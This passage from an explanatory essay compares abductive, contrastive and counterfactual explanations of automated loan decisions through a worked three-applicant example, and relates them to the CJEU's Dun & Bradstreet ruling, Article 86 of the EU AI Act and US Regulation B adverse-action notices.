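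Miller's conclusion about selection is therefore most useful after someone has worked out all the reasons. The bank can then choose the ones that answer Carla's question and check whether leaving out the others will mislead her.

### Which changes would have reversed the decision

Computer scientists have a precise version of the question "why this decision and not another?". Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, say that an abductive explanation tells us why a classifier put an input in its class, while a contrastive explanation tells us why it didn't put the input in a different one. The two questions sound almost the same, but their answers differ. An abductive explanation lists facts that guarantee the decision. A contrastive explanation lists features that could have reversed it:

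```
there is an input x such that:
  x agrees with the applicant on every feature outside the set, and
  output(x) is different from output(applicant)
```

The set must also be minimal, so that no smaller part of it has this property. Here is what happens if we change Ana's answers:

| Changed answers | Resulting application | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| income | same as Carla's | refused |
| debt | income still insufficient | refused |
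| employment | income still insufficient | refused |
| debt and employment | income still insufficient | refused |
| income and debt | income sufficient, debt low, employment short | approved |
| income and employment | same as Ben's | approved |

Ana's contrastive explanations are therefore {income, debt} and {income, employment}. The comparison with Ben gave the second pair because the system approves him and he differs from her in exactly those two features.

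Ana's abductive explanations are {income} and {debt, employment}. Each of her contrastive explanations must share at least one feature with each of these. If we changed only her debt and employment, for example, her income would still be insufficient, and that alone guarantees a refusal. In general, a set of changes that includes no feature from an abductive explanation leaves a guarantee of the old decision in place, so it can't reverse the decision.

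The reverse also holds. If a set shares a feature with every abductive explanation, fixing the features outside the set doesn't guarantee the decision, so some change to the features in the set must lead to a different decision. The contrastive explanations are therefore exactly the smallest sets that "hit" every abductive explanation, and by the same reasoning the abductive explanations are the smallest sets that hit every contrastive one. Computer scientists call this relationship duality. Anyone who has a complete list of one kind can work out the other without consulting the classifier again.

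| Applicant | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, refused | {income}; {debt, employment} | {income, debt}; {income, employment} |
| Ben, approved | {income, employment} | {income}; {employment} |
| Carla, refused | {debt, employment} | {debt}; {employment} |

"The system refused you because your income is insufficient" is a sound deductive explanation of Ana's refusal, but it is poor advice. If Ana raises her income and nothing else changes, she will be in Carla's position, and the system will refuse her again. Neither Carla's debt nor her employment guarantees a refusal by itself, so neither alone explains her refusal deductively, but changing either one would be enough to get her the loan.

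The gap between a sound explanation and good advice also appears outside loan decisions. Fionda and colleagues apply both kinds of explanation to sequences of events, such as the actions of a delivery robot. Their robot must eventually meet every request and must charge in the step right after its battery runs low. In one example, the record has two steps, with a request in each, no deliveries, and a low battery in the second. The low battery guarantees that the record breaks the rules, because the record ends before the robot can charge. But without the low battery, the record would still break the rules, because the robot delivered nothing. One contrastive explanation therefore combines the low battery with the missing delivery in the second step.

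### Counterfactual explanations

A contrastive explanation lists features without saying what values they would need for the decision to be different. This doesn't matter for yes/no features, but a real applicant will want to know how much more she would have to earn.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 that people who face automated decisions should receive counterfactual explanations. These describe a similar case with a different outcome, for example "if your income had been £45,000, you would have got the loan". They thought such statements could help people understand a decision, challenge it or get a better one next time, without anyone having to explain how the system works internally. Their method searches for the input closest to the person's own that leads to the desired output.

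The idea of closeness comes from philosophy. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis held that "if A had been true, B would have been true" holds if B is true in the possible situations that are closest to the actual one among those where A is true. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, apply this to classifiers by counting the features that differ. The two approved applications closest to Ana's each differ from it in two features. Together they give "if your income had been sufficient, and either your debt had not been high or your employment had been long, the system would have approved you". In her case, the if-clause states the bank's whole condition for approval.

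With real data, a decision can have far too many closest cases to list. Ignatiev and colleagues tried to find every closest case for 3,755 decisions by classifiers that combine many small decision trees. For 428 of these decisions, the search hit its five-minute limit before finishing. Of the rest, half had 19 or more closest cases, and one had 17,697.

They therefore developed a shorter kind of counterfactual explanation, which specifies what to change and what to keep the same. They construct it in three steps:

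1. Find a contrastive explanation, together with an input that shows that the change works.
2. Find an abductive explanation of the *new* decision that includes all the changed features. (They prove that there always is one.)
3. Any other features in that abductive explanation must keep their present values. Everything else may vary.

Suppose we change Carla's debt from high to low. Her sufficient income and low debt then guarantee that the system approves her. So she has to lower her debt and keep a sufficient income, but her employment no longer matters.

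Telling people to keep some features the same can prevent bad advice. Consider again the applicant with insufficient income, high debt and long employment. If they took a new job to earn more, the system would refuse them a second time. A simple counterfactual would show only that a sufficient income would have led to approval. The method of Ignatiev and colleagues would also show that their employment has to stay long, which is a reason not to change jobs.

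For the tree-based classifiers, the explanations required changing two features on average and keeping about eight others fixed. Finding each explanation took about two seconds. For small neural networks, the explanations again required changing about two features, but they kept about 21 fixed, which is a lot for an applicant to keep track of. The largest network had only 1,121 adjustable numbers, so the results don't show that the method would work for a language model.

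Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's method changed about 20 features on average in the same tests, and it failed to find a valid case for 8% of the tree-based decisions and 11% of those by neural networks. The comparison counts the changed features but ignores the size of each change, so it may undervalue a method that makes small adjustments to many features. DiCE, a newer method, changed almost as few features as the one by Ignatiev and colleagues and was faster on the trees. But DiCE describes a single approved case and gives no guarantee for cases that differ from it.

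### Impossible and unfair changes

The definition of a counterfactual explanation allows changes that the person could not make. For example, "If you had been ten years younger, the system would have approved you" may be true, and closer to the applicant's actual case than any alternative, but still useless as advice.

Other changes are possible individually but not together. Suppose, as before, that the bank's form marks debt as high for anyone employed for less than two years. Ana's counterfactual with sufficient income, low debt and short employment then describes an application that nobody could submit. If the program includes this constraint, it will offer her only the other option, sufficient income and long employment.

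Unfair changes are harder to deal with. Suppose another bank refuses northerners with high debt but approves everyone else. A refused applicant has two contrastive explanations, {debt} and {postcode}. The bank could reasonably decide not to tell people to move house, and instruct its software never to suggest a new postcode. The applicant will then read that the system would have approved her if her debt had been low. This is true, and she can act on it, but she won't discover that southerners with the same debt get loans.

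The counterfactual about the postcode is absurd as advice, but as an explanation it is the most important thing anyone could tell her. Auditors therefore need the complete list of counterfactuals, as they do with abductive explanations. Removing the postcode is also a choice about which question to answer. It is no help with "What can I do now?", but it may be the only answer to "Why me and not my cousin in the south?"

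A counterfactual also does not guarantee that the applicant will be approved once she has paid off her debt, since the bank may have changed its software by then.

### What European law requires

In its 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice considered which of these explanations the law requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain data about her equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested that her credit was very good.

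An expert appointed by that court listed what the company should disclose, including her data, the mathematical formula, and the value the formula assigned to her for each factor. These items are close to the premises of a DN explanation. The formula serves as the law, and her data and values are the antecedent conditions.

The Court of Justice instead held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The court added that the Austrian judges could find it sufficient for the company to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

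A full DN derivation would therefore satisfy the court for the loan rule, which fits into one sentence, but not for a network with millions of weights. A derivation from the weights is the kind of disclosure the court considered inadequate. Erasmus and colleagues could reply that the court was asking for understanding, which they distinguish from explanation, and that seems to describe the judgment accurately. According to the court, the right is meant to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, and people can't contest a derivation they can't follow.

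Hempel's truth condition fares better. The words "actually applied" exclude a sound justification that had nothing to do with the decision.

Showing how other data would have changed the result means giving counterfactuals, but a single one may not be enough. The court also said that the person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. If the bank tells Ana only that sufficient income and low debt would have led to approval, she won't learn that it considered her employment. Her two contrastive explanations together mention every relevant feature.

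The complete derivation is still useful in court, because a judge who has the formula can check whether the short explanation is true. A company that considers its formula a trade secret must give the protected information to the court or the supervisory authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's.

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that a high-risk AI system played in a decision with serious effects on them, and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The right covers decisions based on a system's output, so it can apply even if a member of staff makes the final decision.

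When a person makes the final decision, deriving the software's output is not enough to explain it. Suppose the software recommends refusing Ana a loan and the loan officer agrees. The loan rule entails the recommendation, but we need a further premise to derive the refusal. That premise is easy to state if the officer always follows the software, but if the officer sometimes overrules it, the explanation has to include the officer's own reasons.

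It is unclear whether Ana could use this right in December 2026. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left that date and Article 86 unchanged but postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify systems like the bank's as high-risk. The right therefore seems to be in force before the category it depends on. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the later date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exemption could keep a bank's existing software outside Article 86 for years.

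### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law requires less explanation of how a system works but is more specific about what a refusal letter must contain. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, applicants who are refused credit are entitled to the specific principal reasons. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach the required score, so "not the right fit" would not be enough either.

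The official commentary on the regulation says that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered. It also says that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In Hempel's terms, the lender has to disclose the most important antecedent conditions but can leave out the law. A full DN derivation would contain the required reasons, but they would be hard to find in a long one, so the lender would still have to pick them out.

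The commentary suggests a way to do this for scoring systems. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. For the single unit that reproduces the loan rule, two kinds of applicant only just reach the required total of 2. Both have sufficient income. One kind has low debt and short employment, and the other has high debt and long employment, like Ben. If they are equally common, the comparison looks like this:

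| Factor | Average points of those who just passed | Ana's points | Carla's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| income | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| debt | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| employment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Carla falls short by half a point each on debt and employment, so her letter would give the two reasons in her abductive explanation. Ana falls short by 2 points on income and by half a point each on the other two factors, so her letter would put income first. If the bank treated income as the only principal reason, its letter to Ana would be true and specific, but she could spend a year raising her income, apply again, and receive the same letter as Carla.
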